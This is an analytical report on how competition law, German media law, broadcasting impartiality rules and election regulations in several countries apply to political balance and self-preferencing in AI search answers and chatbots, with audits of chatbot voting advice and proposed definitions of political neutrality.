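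The Digital Markets Act can accommodate AI-generated answers better than its age suggests. Its definition of ranking applies whatever technology presents the results, even if the user sees only one result. The Commission's broad view of prominence could cover how much space an answer gives each service, whether the answer names the service, and whether the user can book through it.

The British rule clearly covers the links in the overview. It is less clear whether a sentence that paraphrases the comparison site without showing it counts as presenting a search result. A separate CMA requirement partly fills this gap by making Google take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately. The comparison site could then get credit for its facts, though not necessarily an equal chance of being recommended.

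Self-preferencing could appear in the wording, for instance if the overview recommended Google's hotel service by name and called the rest "other sites". It could appear in the links, if they led to another Google search or to Google Maps when a rival's page would have served the user equally well. Google could also take prices from a rival and put its own booking button beneath them. Outsiders can see all of this on the screen, but an investigator would need Google's records to find out whether the model fetched a rival's page and did not use it.

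To test whether AI Overviews favor Google's own services, a tester would have to run many queries several times, because the sources can change when someone repeats a query. The tester would also have to compare Google's services with similar ones from other companies. Comparing pages of similar quality and relevance that differ mainly in who owns them would be fairer than just counting links. YouTube, for example, might receive most of the video links because it has most of the relevant videos.

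Google might also favour itself without meaning to. If Google Maps appears in a model's training text far more often than any other map service, the model may recommend it even though nobody at Google chose that result. Under the Digital Markets Act, intent or negligence matters for a fine, but the duty itself concerns how Google treats the services, so the Commission could order Google to correct an accidental preference. The British rule is harder to apply because it is about the criteria Google uses, and a preference a model learned from its training text is not a criterion in the ordinary sense.

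### Rival businesses and rival opinions

None of these rules requires a balance of opinions. If the minimum-wage answer relied on three newspapers that all opposed an increase, Google would not be favouring a service of its own, so the ban in Article 6(5) would not help readers who wanted the other side. The British rule would not help them either if the three newspapers scored best on relevance and quality.

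German media law protects journalistic publishers against some kinds of unequal treatment, but the CMA's list of forbidden considerations covers commercial and legal ones and does not mention political views. A newspaper might argue that ranking it lower for its politics is not "objective", though the CMA has not endorsed that reading. The newspaper would have a much clearer case if Google had ranked it lower for bringing a lawsuit, but no case if its only complaint were that the answer left out the argument for a higher minimum wage.

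## Media diversity rules and the German decisions on AI search

A newspaper that Google ranked lower for its politics would have a better case under German media law than under the British rule. The State Media Treaty, which Germany's 16 federal states agreed in 2020, forbids large search engines from discriminating against journalism. Its purpose is to keep a wide range of media visible to the public, whereas competition law deals mainly with markets. In July 2026 German regulators applied the treaty to AI answers for the first time.

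### What the State Media Treaty requires

Sections 91 to 96 of the treaty govern media intermediaries. A media intermediary is an online service that gathers, selects and presents other people's journalism to the public, perhaps alongside other material, without combining it into a single package. Search engines, social networks and news aggregators normally qualify. A service that publishes its own material can still qualify if it also presents other people's journalism.

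Section 91 exempts services with fewer than a million monthly users in Germany, services that specialise in listing goods or services for sale, and purely private services. Section 92 requires all other services to name an agent in Germany who can receive legal documents. Section 95 requires them to give regulators documents on request, and Section 96 lets regulators write more detailed rules.

The transparency rule in Section 93 requires an intermediary to publish its criteria for admitting content and its main criteria for gathering, selecting and presenting it, where users can easily find them. The intermediary must also explain how it weights those criteria and how its algorithms work. In its November 2026 account of AI Overviews, Google mentions relevance, quality, layout and a diverse set of sources, but a list of criteria without their weights would not satisfy Section 93.

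Section 94 forbids intermediaries to discriminate against journalistic publications whose visibility they influence especially strongly. The treaty recognises only two forms of discrimination, and both must be systematic. In one, the intermediary departs from its published criteria, without an objective reason, to help or harm a particular publication. Google would do this if it said it ranked news by relevance and quality but repeatedly demoted a left-wing newspaper that scored well on both. In the other, the intermediary follows its criteria, but the criteria themselves hinder certain publications. A rule that favoured sites with millions of visitors might do this to local newspapers.

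In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion the regulators commissioned, Oster and Busch (2026) give the example of deliberately showing some publications more or less often because of their politics as systematic discrimination. Under Section 94, the publication concerned has the right to complain, but a reader who finds the results one-sided does not. Regulators can also act on their own initiative in obvious cases.

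Germany has 14 regional media authorities, whose heads sit on the Commission for Licensing and Supervision, known as ZAK. According to the treaty text published by Bavaria's media authority (BLM), ZAK decides cases about intermediaries by majority, and the regional authority responsible for the company must carry out the decision. Section 109 lets that authority take whatever measures are necessary, from a formal objection to a ban, but it may impose a ban only if no milder measure would work.

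### The evidence on diversity

The regulators' concern about AI search rests largely on another study they commissioned. *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen und ihre Auswirkungen auf die Meinungsvielfalt* (Lewandowski, 2025) compared established search engines such as Google and Bing with newer services such as Perplexity and ChatGPT. According to Oster and Busch's summary of the findings, AI answers reduce traffic to other websites and so threaten the income that pays for good reporting. As a result, material that doesn't need to make money, probably including press releases and campaign sites, could become more prominent.

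Lewandowski also found that the layout of an AI answer can make other results less visible, and that people who already have an answer may no longer care about its sources. But he accepts that AI answers can increase the variety of information available online.

These findings are more about who gets read and paid than about which opinions appear in the answers. Someone who would have opened only the first of ten links might well see more views in a summary. The financial argument is that in the longer term, if fewer newspapers can afford to report on the minimum wage, later answers will have less reporting to draw on, even if the model summarizes what remains fairly.

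### The decisions on Google and Perplexity

Regulators opened proceedings against both companies in January 2026. Hartung reports in *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen* that the authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein handled Google's case and the one for Berlin and Brandenburg handled Perplexity's. ZAK announced its decisions on 14 July.

The commission classified each service in two ways, according to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*. It treated the text of an answer as the company's own content, so the Digital Services Act's exemption for other people's material doesn't apply. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) had taken the same view of AI Overviews in May. The commission treated the choice and placement of links as a media intermediary's work, because they affect which journalism people find.

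ZAK found that Google had broken the transparency rules and discriminated against journalism. Google puts its own summary above the search results, which pushes down the links, including those to journalistic sites. Perplexity had named no agent in Germany and had not published the required information, but ZAK did not find that it had discriminated. The Decoder wrote that the same concerns should in theory apply to Perplexity, since the two services work in much the same way. ZAK may have treated them differently because Section 94 protects only publications whose visibility the intermediary influences especially strongly, and Google has far more users.

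The orders are based on Section 109 and took effect immediately. According to Hartung, they require the companies to stop hindering journalistic publishers, to publish the missing information and to name an agent, where applicable. They do not appear to include fines. It is also unclear whether Google would have to move its summary, shrink it or show more links beside it.

The companies had a month to challenge the orders. No court appears to have ruled on either by early December. Digital Policy Alert's *Commission on Licensing and Supervision issued decision finding German media law applicable* (2026) lists the Google decision as in force since 14 July. The database lists the Perplexity decision, which also covers an AI news feature, the same way.

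Google had already disputed the German regulators' jurisdiction in January, according to heise online's *AI Overviews*, and named the European Commission and the Irish data protection authority as its main points of contact. It also denied that AI Overviews were directly responsible for a fall in clicks.

The objection about jurisdiction is serious. The Digital Services Act fully harmonises the rules within its scope, so member states cannot add their own rules on the same subject. Oster and Busch reply that the EU has no power to harmonise media diversity law, so the German states remain free to regulate intermediaries to protect diversity. A court would therefore have to decide whether the July orders actually serve that purpose. Google's argument is strongest for the links, because the regulators treat Google as an intermediary there, and the Act covers intermediaries.

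The finding of discrimination is also open to challenge. An AI Overview pushes down a conservative newspaper, a socialist newspaper and a local business's website alike, so it is not obvious which publication suffers discrimination. The regulators compare all of these with Google's own text, which does not compete for its position. This resembles the complaint about self-preferencing in competition law, but it fits Section 94 less easily because that section was written with particular publications in mind.

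Even if the order survives, moving the links higher may not bring many readers back, as The Decoder points out, because few people click on sources. Christine Jury-Fischer of Corint Media, which manages rights for media companies, was more hopeful and told Hartung that the decision might help publishers stay visible. She also complained that large technology companies use other people's content for little or no payment.

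### Oster and Busch on the text and the links

The opinion by the law professors Jan Oster and Christoph Busch, published in June, broadly supports ZAK's double classification but sets the boundary differently.

They argue that an AI answer is normally the company's own content, even when it summarises a source accurately. If an AI service condenses an academic article into bullet points, the article's author did not write those points and may disagree with them. A court in Kiel had reasoned similarly about a false statement produced by software, holding that a company that chooses to answer queries automatically cannot claim it had no part in the result.

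Even if the material did count as other people's, Oster and Busch would attribute it to the company, because the model rewords and reformats sources and sometimes mixes unrelated ones. They make an exception for passages that readers can clearly recognise as someone else's, such as marked quotations.

A linked page, by contrast, is always someone else's content. But in their view, whether the company acts as an intermediary in choosing it depends on the link's purpose. If the minimum-wage answer has three links beneath it as further reading, the company is an intermediary and Section 94 applies to the choice. If a link supports a particular sentence, such as an estimate of job losses, the company chooses it as an author would choose a footnote, and Section 94 does not apply.

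Oster and Busch, citing Lewandowski, think that most links are of the further-reading kind. But under their distinction, a company could escape the duty of equal treatment by citing its sources more precisely, which readers would want it to do anyway. ZAK seems to have avoided this problem by counting both source references and lists of links as intermediation.

Oster and Busch would address the position of the answer above the links mainly through competition law, including the ban on self-preferencing. They add that competition law cannot replace media law here because diversity is not its aim. ZAK went further by treating the position as a breach of Section 94.

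They also warn against applying the treaty's rules for intermediaries by analogy to AI answers that the wording doesn't cover. German constitutional law requires a clear statutory basis before an authority restricts anyone's rights, and this counts against the analogy even though the rules were written for algorithms and seem to suit AI answers. They think AI companies can generally rely on freedom of communication, one of the rights at stake, and expect courts to protect an answer more strongly the more closely it reflects a human decision.

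### The gap and the proposed new category

Oster and Busch call the result a contradiction in the law. A company that lists other people's pages must disclose its criteria and treat journalism equally. If it instead writes its own answer from those pages, it is liable for anything unlawful in the answer but has neither of those duties for the text itself.

Oster and Busch give the example of an AI search engine that invents misinformation shortly before a federal election. The company is responsible for the text, but German law has no general rule that content must be true. Provisions such as those against malicious defamation cover only special cases. Oster and Busch argue that a duty like Section 93 could help expose the misinformation, and one like Section 94 could help prevent it. The second claim is doubtful, because a model that treats every newspaper equally can still make something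 up.

The EU's Digital Services Act may fill part of the gap, because ChatGPT's designation under it as a very large search engine obliges OpenAI to assess risks to public debate and elections. But before the designation, Oster and Busch argued that the Act, as worded, doesn't normally cover a company's own AI answers, and OpenAI could use their reasoning to contest the designation. They also gave arguments for the Commission's view, including that the Act is meant to be technology-neutral and that lawmakers hadn't foreseen AI search.

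They want the states to create a new legal category for AI search engines, between platforms and publishers. Its duties would include:

- taking responsibility for AI-generated content
- taking all technically possible and necessary steps against invented content, systematic distortion and the suppression of data
- naming and linking to sources, at no extra charge
- disclosing information about how the model was trained
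- not discriminating against journalism when generating answers
- making especially trustworthy providers, such as public broadcasters, easy to find
- telling users when an answer has been tailored to their presumed interests

Wolfgang Schulz, director of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, also thinks the existing categories no longer fit. He told a symposium in June that AI increasingly challenges the distinction between one's own content and other people's, according to the institute's *Where Search and AI Converge—and the Media Might Fall Silent* (2026).

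But the proposal leaves difficult questions open. Oster and Busch say that AI companies should be responsible for their answers, but also that it would make sense to give them the same liability protection as hosts in exchange for special duties. Legislators would have to choose between these positions or find a way to combine them. The duty to prevent systematic distortion also requires a standard for an undistorted answer, and Oster and Busch leave the details to the companies out of respect for the companies' rights.

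The pending reform of the treaty does not adopt the new category. The 10 June draft, contained in Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026), is mainly meant to implement several EU laws. It adds definitions of printed matter but none of AI search. It changes Section 94 only by adding a reference to a European Media Freedom Act rule for very large online platforms, which EU law treats separately from search engines.

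The reform has become less relevant to AI companies in one respect. According to Oster and Busch, a June 2025 draft had the media authorities enforce the EU AI Act's transparency duties across broadcasting and online media. The new draft limits that role to media companies that use AI for journalism or advertising, which would normally exclude OpenAI and Perplexity.

The heads of the state governments approved the draft for consultation with their parliaments on 25 June, before ZAK announced its decisions, and they plan to sign it by January 2027. The new category could still come later. *Federal states propose new digital media treaty* (Meese, 2025) describes the measures on EU law as the first part of a package, and Oster and Busch note that the states' broadcasting commission already had a paper with similar ideas in October 2025.

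### Visible sources and the opinions inside an answer

Suppose again that the minimum-wage answer links to three newspapers that all oppose an increase. If Google had systematically left out a fourth newspaper because it supported an increase, that newspaper could complain under Section 94. But if the three newspapers scored best on Google's published criteria, and those criteria did not hinder the fourth, Google would not be in breach, even though the reader saw only one side.

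An answer could also link to newspapers fairly while its text favors one side, by giving a careful estimate for only that side. Section 94 would not correct this imbalance, because every newspaper got its link. If the model answered from its training alone and showed no links, Section 94 would have no selection of journalism to govern.

The proposed category would go a little further by letting a newspaper complain that the model had fetched its reporting and then systematically ignored it when writing the answer. This might bring more views into the text, but the right would still belong only to newspapers. If the answer left out an argument that no newspaper had made, nobody could complain on behalf of that argument or of a reader who wanted to hear it.

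The duty to make public broadcasters easy to find shows that a diversity rule can be far from neutral. It might protect serious reporting from being crowded out, but it would also require lawmakers or regulators to decide which providers deserve special trust. People who think public broadcasters lean to one side would see the duty as official bias. German law already has comparable rules for media platforms and user interfaces, so the idea is less radical there than in the United States.

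German law requires journalistic online publications to follow recognised journalistic principles. But Oster and Busch conclude that AI search answers are not journalism, since no person reviews them before they appear. Classifying them as journalism would also give AI companies privileges such as the protection of sources. Without that classification, an AI answer must be lawful, but German media law does not require it to be balanced.

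## Balance between opinions in broadcasting and elections

Broadcasters are the main exception to the rule that publishers may be as one-sided as they like within the law. American radio and television stations had a legal duty to air opposing views for nearly forty years, and British stations still have such a duty. Election authorities have recently begun to make rules about chatbots' political answers, though some of these rules are meant to keep chatbots from answering rather than to make their answers balanced.

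### The Fairness Doctrine

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, set out the Fairness Doctrine in 1949. A station had to devote a reasonable amount of time to controversial issues of public importance and give contrasting views a reasonable chance to be heard, though not necessarily equal time. Those views could air in a later programme, because the FCC considered a station's output as a whole and asked whether the owner had acted reasonably and in good faith.

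The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine without dissent in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A small Pennsylvania station had broadcast a preacher's attack on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a critical book about Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time. The Court upheld the order, reasoning that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government could make licence holders share theirs with others. The broadcasters warned that they would drop controversial subjects to avoid the trouble, but the Court thought this speculative and said it could reconsider if it happened.

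Five years later the Court refused to allow a similar duty for newspapers. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for Florida's legislature, used a 1913 state right-of-reply law to demand that the *Miami Herald* print his replies to its hostile editorials. His side argued that so few people could afford to start a newspaper that the existing owners controlled local debate. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for a unanimous Court, described this argument at length but struck down the law without mentioning *Red Lion*. He reasoned that editors might avoid controversy because printing compulsory replies costs money and takes up space. Even if the replies cost nothing, he wrote, the law would still interfere with editors' choice of what to print.

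In 1985 the FCC concluded that the doctrine was having the effect the broadcasters had predicted, and that cable and new stations had given audiences far more choice. Congress passed a bill in 1987 to write the doctrine into law, but Ronald Reagan vetoed it, and the FCC abolished the doctrine that August. The Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*.

The first half of the doctrine would count against chatbots refusing political questions, and the second half against their giving one-sided answers. But judging balance across the whole output, as was done with stations, would not work well for chatbots, because one that gave half its users the case for a higher minimum wage and the other half the case against might comply even though no user had seen both.

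### Due impartiality in Britain

Ofcom, the British media regulator, requires broadcast news to be duly impartial on any subject. Other programmes must be duly impartial when they deal with political or industrial controversy or current public policy. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. Broadcasters need not divide time equally or represent every argument. Whether coverage is duly impartial also depends on the channel, its audience's expectations and how clearly the broadcaster signals its approach. A series can achieve balance over several programmes, but on major controversies each programme or group of clearly linked programmes must give due weight to a wide range of significant views.

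Ofcom mostly acts on complaints after a broadcast. It watches the recording, which broadcasters must keep for several weeks, and decides whether the subject falls under the rules. It then looks for anything that reflected other views, such as a guest, a critical question from the presenter or a fair summary of the opposing case. The broadcaster can respond, and Ofcom must weigh the broadcaster's freedom of expression before publishing a decision. Serious or repeated breaches can lead to a fine or the loss of a licence.

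In 2019 Ofcom fined the Russian state channel RT £200,000 over seven programmes, most of them about the Salisbury poisonings or the war in Syria. RT argued that its viewers already knew the dominant British view from other media. The High Court rejected that argument, as did the Court of Appeal in 2021. An AI company would be making much the same argument if it defended a slanted answer by saying that users could consult other chatbots.

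The word "due" also allows Ofcom to avoid requiring false balance, although the results can be odd. In 2007 Channel 4 showed *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a documentary which denied that people were causing climate change. Ofcom decided that this question was no longer politically controversial, so the impartiality rules did not apply to the four parts of the film about the science, and Channel 4 did not have to include the mainstream view in them. The fifth part, on policy towards poor countries, was still controversial and broke the rules. The Code's duty of accuracy did not cover the documentary either, because it applies only to news. Ofcom used that duty in 2018, when it criticised the BBC's *Today* programme for failing to challenge the former chancellor Nigel Lawson's false claim that world temperatures had fallen over the previous decade.

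The minimum-wage answer would need to meet both duties, accuracy for the evidence on jobs and due weight for the question of values, because due impartiality alone could leave the evidence unchecked.

### Whether the reasons carry over to search and chatbots

*Red Lion* rested on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, which does not limit search engines. Money, habit and default settings on phones do limit competition, and a defender of balance would say that a search monopoly narrows choice as much as scarce frequencies do. Burger heard the same argument about newspapers and did not accept it. The argument is weaker still for chatbots, since users can switch between several well-known ones or run an open model on their own computers. The best reply is that models trained on similar text may share a slant, so switching might not bring a different view.

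Licensing is a kind of bargain in which the state lets a broadcaster use a frequency and the broadcaster accepts duties in return. Search engines and chatbots generally have no such licence in Western democracies, so a defender of balance duties could look for another benefit to trade. In 2019 Senator Josh Hawley proposed making large platforms prove their political neutrality to keep their Section 230 protection, but Congress did not pass his bill. A search engine would have had a lot to lose under that bargain, but a chatbot company would have less, because Section 230 may not protect its AI's own words anyway. A government could also start licensing chatbots, but if it did so to impose balance, it could not then use the licence to justify the requirement.

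Public funding is a good reason for the BBC to be impartial, because households of every political persuasion pay for it. It cannot be the whole reason for the British impartiality rule, which also binds commercial channels. The funding argument would apply to a chatbot that a government ran for its citizens, but not to Google Search or ChatGPT.

Of the arguments for balance rules in broadcasting, the one about reach applies best to AI-generated answers. The European Court of Human Rights relied on the immediate and powerful effect of broadcasting when it upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio in 2013. It thought the internet had less impact because people choose what they look at. That describes a list of search results fairly well, but someone using a chatbot chooses the question and then gets a single fluent answer. Experiments have found that such answers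 can change opinions. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), one in ten people in a Dutch survey of more than 1,000 were likely to ask AI for voting advice.

One objection is that popular newspapers also have enormous reach, and neither Britain nor the United States requires them to be impartial. A defender could answer that a newspaper's readers usually know its politics, whereas many people expect a chatbot to have none. That answer would probably not be enough in the United States, because the Supreme Court in *Moody* rejected laws meant to correct the mix of opinions.

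Balance is also harder to check in a chatbot than in a broadcast. Everyone who watched RT saw the same programme, so any viewer could complain and Ofcom could check the recording. A chatbot's replies are private and vary, so a regulator would have to ask it many questions and look for a pattern in the answers.

### Testing chatbots as voting advisers

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested the voting advice of four chatbots before the general election of 29 October 2025. According to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), the authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok the policy preferences of 1,500 fictitious voters and asked for the three parties that matched best. It compared the results with those of Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two websites that match users' views to parties' positions.

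Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56 percent of cases, and in more than 80 percent for one chatbot. Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) compares this with opinion polls, which gave the two parties 20 and 16 percent, and notes that 15 parties had seats in parliament. The comparison with polls is loose because fictitious voters need not resemble real ones. The stronger evidence is that four parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), almost never came first, even when a voter's views matched theirs exactly.

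Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the right-wing PVV came first in 30 percent of cases and the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in 25 percent. A simple count of left and right would have looked nearly even and missed most of the slant, which was against the smaller parties and those between the two.

Tests in other countries found different patterns. In Denmark, researchers used a candidate questionnaire from the 2022 election and placed the models in the centre or to the left of it (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). In Germany, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) found that a model recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula that matches voters with parties on the issues they care about most. The model hardly ever recommended two other parties, Die Linke and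 the BSW.

But Atkinson and Saproza also found that most people would get a closer match to their policy views by following the model's advice. The Dutch authority concluded that chatbots consistently fail as voting aids, but it had compared them with websites built for the purpose. A chatbot could do worse than those websites and still help someone who would otherwise have chosen a party on little information. This is a reason for caution about banning such advice.

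The Dutch authority could only warn voters and urge companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked about AI voting aids for local elections, at least one of which had recommended parties that weren't standing. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (2026), the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, replied that no Dutch body had the power to act against them. He said the government had never taken a role in voting aids because it must stay neutral in election debates. A letter to parliament from his ministry dated 2 July, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), shows that he was still studying what the government's role should be.

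The EU's AI Act has a high-risk category for systems intended to influence how people vote. A purpose-built AI voting aid might fall into it, but a general chatbot probably doesn't, because its maker does not intend it for that use. Heerma said that Dutch law did not yet provide a sufficient basis for regulating the use of other chatbots as voting aids.

### Brazil's ban on recommendations

Brazil went much further before its October 2026 presidential election. *Resolução nº 23.755*, issued in March 2026 by the country's highest electoral court, the TSE, bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates or parties, even if the user asks. The companies also may not express opinions, recommend a vote or favour anyone politically, directly or indirectly. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil is preparing for its first real AI election* notes that the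 rules don't define "chatbots" or "generative AI", although they are clearly aimed at both.

This rule requires silence on certain questions rather than balance. A chatbot could describe every candidate's record in equal detail, rank the candidates by criteria the user had chosen, and still break the rule. It could comply by declining to answer, which the first half of the Fairness Doctrine discouraged.

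The companies were slow to comply. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported that chatbots were still answering the question "who is the best candidate?" in April. *Boca de IA* (2026), a study by the Brazilian technology institute ITS Rio, put the same questions to seven chatbots in March, before the rule took effect, and again in May. The average share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66 to about 78 percent. Meta AI's share rose from 0 to 100 percent, perhaps because Meta had switched to a new model in April. Claude's rose from 17 to 55 percent, while DeepSeek's fell from 73 to 36. The institute asked each chatbot only about a dozen questions, so one answer could change a chatbot's share by eight or nine points.

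ITS Rio had no settled case law to go by, so it took a strict approach and counted any ranking as a breach, whatever the criterion. In one reply reproduced in the study, Claude said it would not be appropriate to name the best candidate, then listed the main contenders with their poll results. A voter might find that useful and fair, but the candidates with the lowest support, whom few of the chatbots mentioned, might reasonably complain that a list based on polls favours those already ahead.

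The TSE's *Portaria nº 463, de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026) set out what online services, including search engines and generative AI, had to put in their plans for complying with the election rules. *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026) reports that eleven platforms filed documents, some of which described ways to avoid recommending a vote. In late August, *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reported that chatbots tested by the campaign group Eko made errors about the election and sometimes suggested candidates. In September, prosecutors were investigating the large technology companies and asked the TSE about its meetings with AI platforms, according to *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026).

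By October chatbots were generally avoiding recommendations, according to a survey by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institute. But when they named both President Lula and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, they put Lula first 98.7 percent of the time. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, cautions that this is not a sign of political preference. Listing the sitting president first, or whoever leads a poll, could produce the same result, while alphabetical order would have put Bolsonaro first. Every list needs some order, so chatbots could comply with an absolute ban on "prioritising" candidates only by shuffling the names or not giving lists.

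Brazil's ban on open recommendations is far easier to check than a duty to give each party due weight, because the court need not decide how much weight each party deserves. The ban on indirect favouritism raises a similar difficulty to a due-weight rule, because the court would have to judge which facts and omissions helped a candidate.

### Rules that serve the government

If a user asked a chatbot whether the government had managed the economy well, a duty like due impartiality would require the answer to include serious criticism as well as a defence. Under Brazil's rule, the chatbot could report growth and unemployment but could not give a verdict that helped or hurt a candidate. A law requiring it to follow the government's line would stop it from challenging the official view.

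India's 2024 advisory began as a complaint about bias but could have given the government a great deal of control. A journalist had asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described them that way. It was more guarded about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, so the complaint about uneven treatment was reasonable. But the deputy IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, called Gemini's handling of the question malicious and illegal, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024).

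On 1 March, weeks before a general election, India's IT ministry told companies to ensure that their systems did not permit bias or threaten the electoral process. It also told them to get the government's explicit approval before deploying unreliable or insufficiently tested models. This requirement could have let a ministry in Modi's government decide in advance whether a model was fit to answer questions about him.

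About a fortnight later, the ministry dropped the approval requirement but kept the warning about bias and elections (Mishra, 2024, *MeitY's fresh advisory on AI does away with govt approval*). A note by the law firm JSA, *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, describes the 15 March version as replacing the earlier one. Neither version set a standard for telling a biased answer from an unwelcome one. By then Google had restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer in India, so in practice the demand for unbiased answers reduced the number of questions answered.

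China's rules openly require chatbots to support the official position. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

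A technical standard from February 2024 turned these duties into tests. A company must keep a list of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those tested. The company must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, image and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these. A chatbot in China therefore can't comply by declining every political question. Models from outside China, which the Oversight Board found more reluctant to write criticism of restrictive governments, had no such limit on refusals.

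## How companies and researchers define and measure even-handedness

Outside China, AI companies mostly decide for themselves what counts as a fair political answer, and they run some of the best-known tests of whether their own models meet that standard. Independent researchers have proposed other definitions and tests, and the same model can look balanced under one definition or test and slanted under another.

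### The companies' rules and Wikipedia's

Google's statement that political leanings don't influence its search rankings is not a promise that the first page of results will contain both sides of an argument. If the evidence favours one side, Google relies on its quality criteria. Its guide tells raters to give the lowest rating to pages with harmful claims that contradict well-established expert consensus. For Gemini, Google promises something closer to balance. A spokesperson told the *Washington Post* that Gemini is "designed to provide balanced responses that don't favor any political ideology", according to Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*

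OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the February 2025 version, models should have no agenda of their own and should take an objective point of view by default. On a disputed question, they should describe the significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, and give each view attention in proportion to its support. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule on objectivity as "user-level", which means that users can override it, for example by asking for a one-sided speech for a school debate.

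Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. It should describe each view in terms that the people who hold it would recognise and support. Claude should try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and should be accurate on every topic. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a mediator or civil servant who serves people across political divides. It is more explicit about evidence than the 2025 document, adding that this role does not excuse false balance and that Claude should say plainly what clear evidence shows.

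Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. This aim can conflict with accuracy, because an accurate answer may sound partisan when one party disputes the evidence. The rules cover only Anthropic's own products, so a company that builds its own chatbot on Claude can give it a political outlook, within Anthropic's usage policy.

xAI publishes the system prompts for Grok. A 2025 version allowed Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer, or for a fixed format, on a subjective political question and look for a non-partisan view instead. It also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and to make politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. If the evidence favours one side, then, Grok should say so, though these instructions made it suspicious of the press from the start.

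Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy is much older and gives more guidance on how much weight each view should get. Articles must represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources rather than among the public or Wikipedia's editors. A small minority's view gets little space, and a tiny minority's may get none outside an article about that view, so the article on the Earth does not present a flat Earth as a rival theory. On the minimum wage, an editor would check how published estimates of job losses divide and attribute the moral arguments to the people who make them.

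OpenAI's rule is the closest to Wikipedia's, but a chatbot can't copy Wikipedia's process. Wikipedia's editors argue about which sources are reliable and how much weight each deserves, and readers can look up those arguments. A chatbot makes these judgments separately for each answer, and nobody sees them. Weighing views by their sources also shifts disputes about bias to the choice of sources. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, accuses it of excluding conservative sources.

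### Stray's maximum equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard that depends on readers rather than sources. Asked about a controversial topic, a model should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their view, with the same percentage approving on each side. He calls this maximum equal approval. Suppose researchers showed three answers about the minimum wage to supporters and opponents of an increase, with these invented results:

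| Answer | Supporters who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for an increase and mentions objections briefly | 90% | 50% |
| Gives each side's best case, with comparable evidence | 65% | 65% |
| Says only that opinions differ | 30% | 30% |

The first answer has the highest average approval, 70 percent, but opponents like it much less than supporters do. The third treats both sides equally but satisfies few people on either. Under Stray's rule, the second answer is the best choice.

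Real approval figures would rarely match exactly. If a fourth answer scored 75 percent with supporters and 68 percent with opponents, a rule requiring equal approval would still pick the second answer, even though both sides thought the fourth was fairer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) avoids this by first discarding any answer if another has more approval on one side and no less on the other. This leaves the first and fourth answers, and it picks the fourth because the gap between the two sides is smaller.

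Stray rejected a simpler rule, that AI should never change anyone's political views. Developers could train a model to have no effect on how people intend to vote, but such a model would discourage people from changing their minds even when they should, perhaps by hiding information or lying. By this reasoning, the shift toward the Democratic candidate in Potter and colleagues' experiment is not in itself evidence of bias. It matters whether the shift came from good arguments or from omissions and manipulation.

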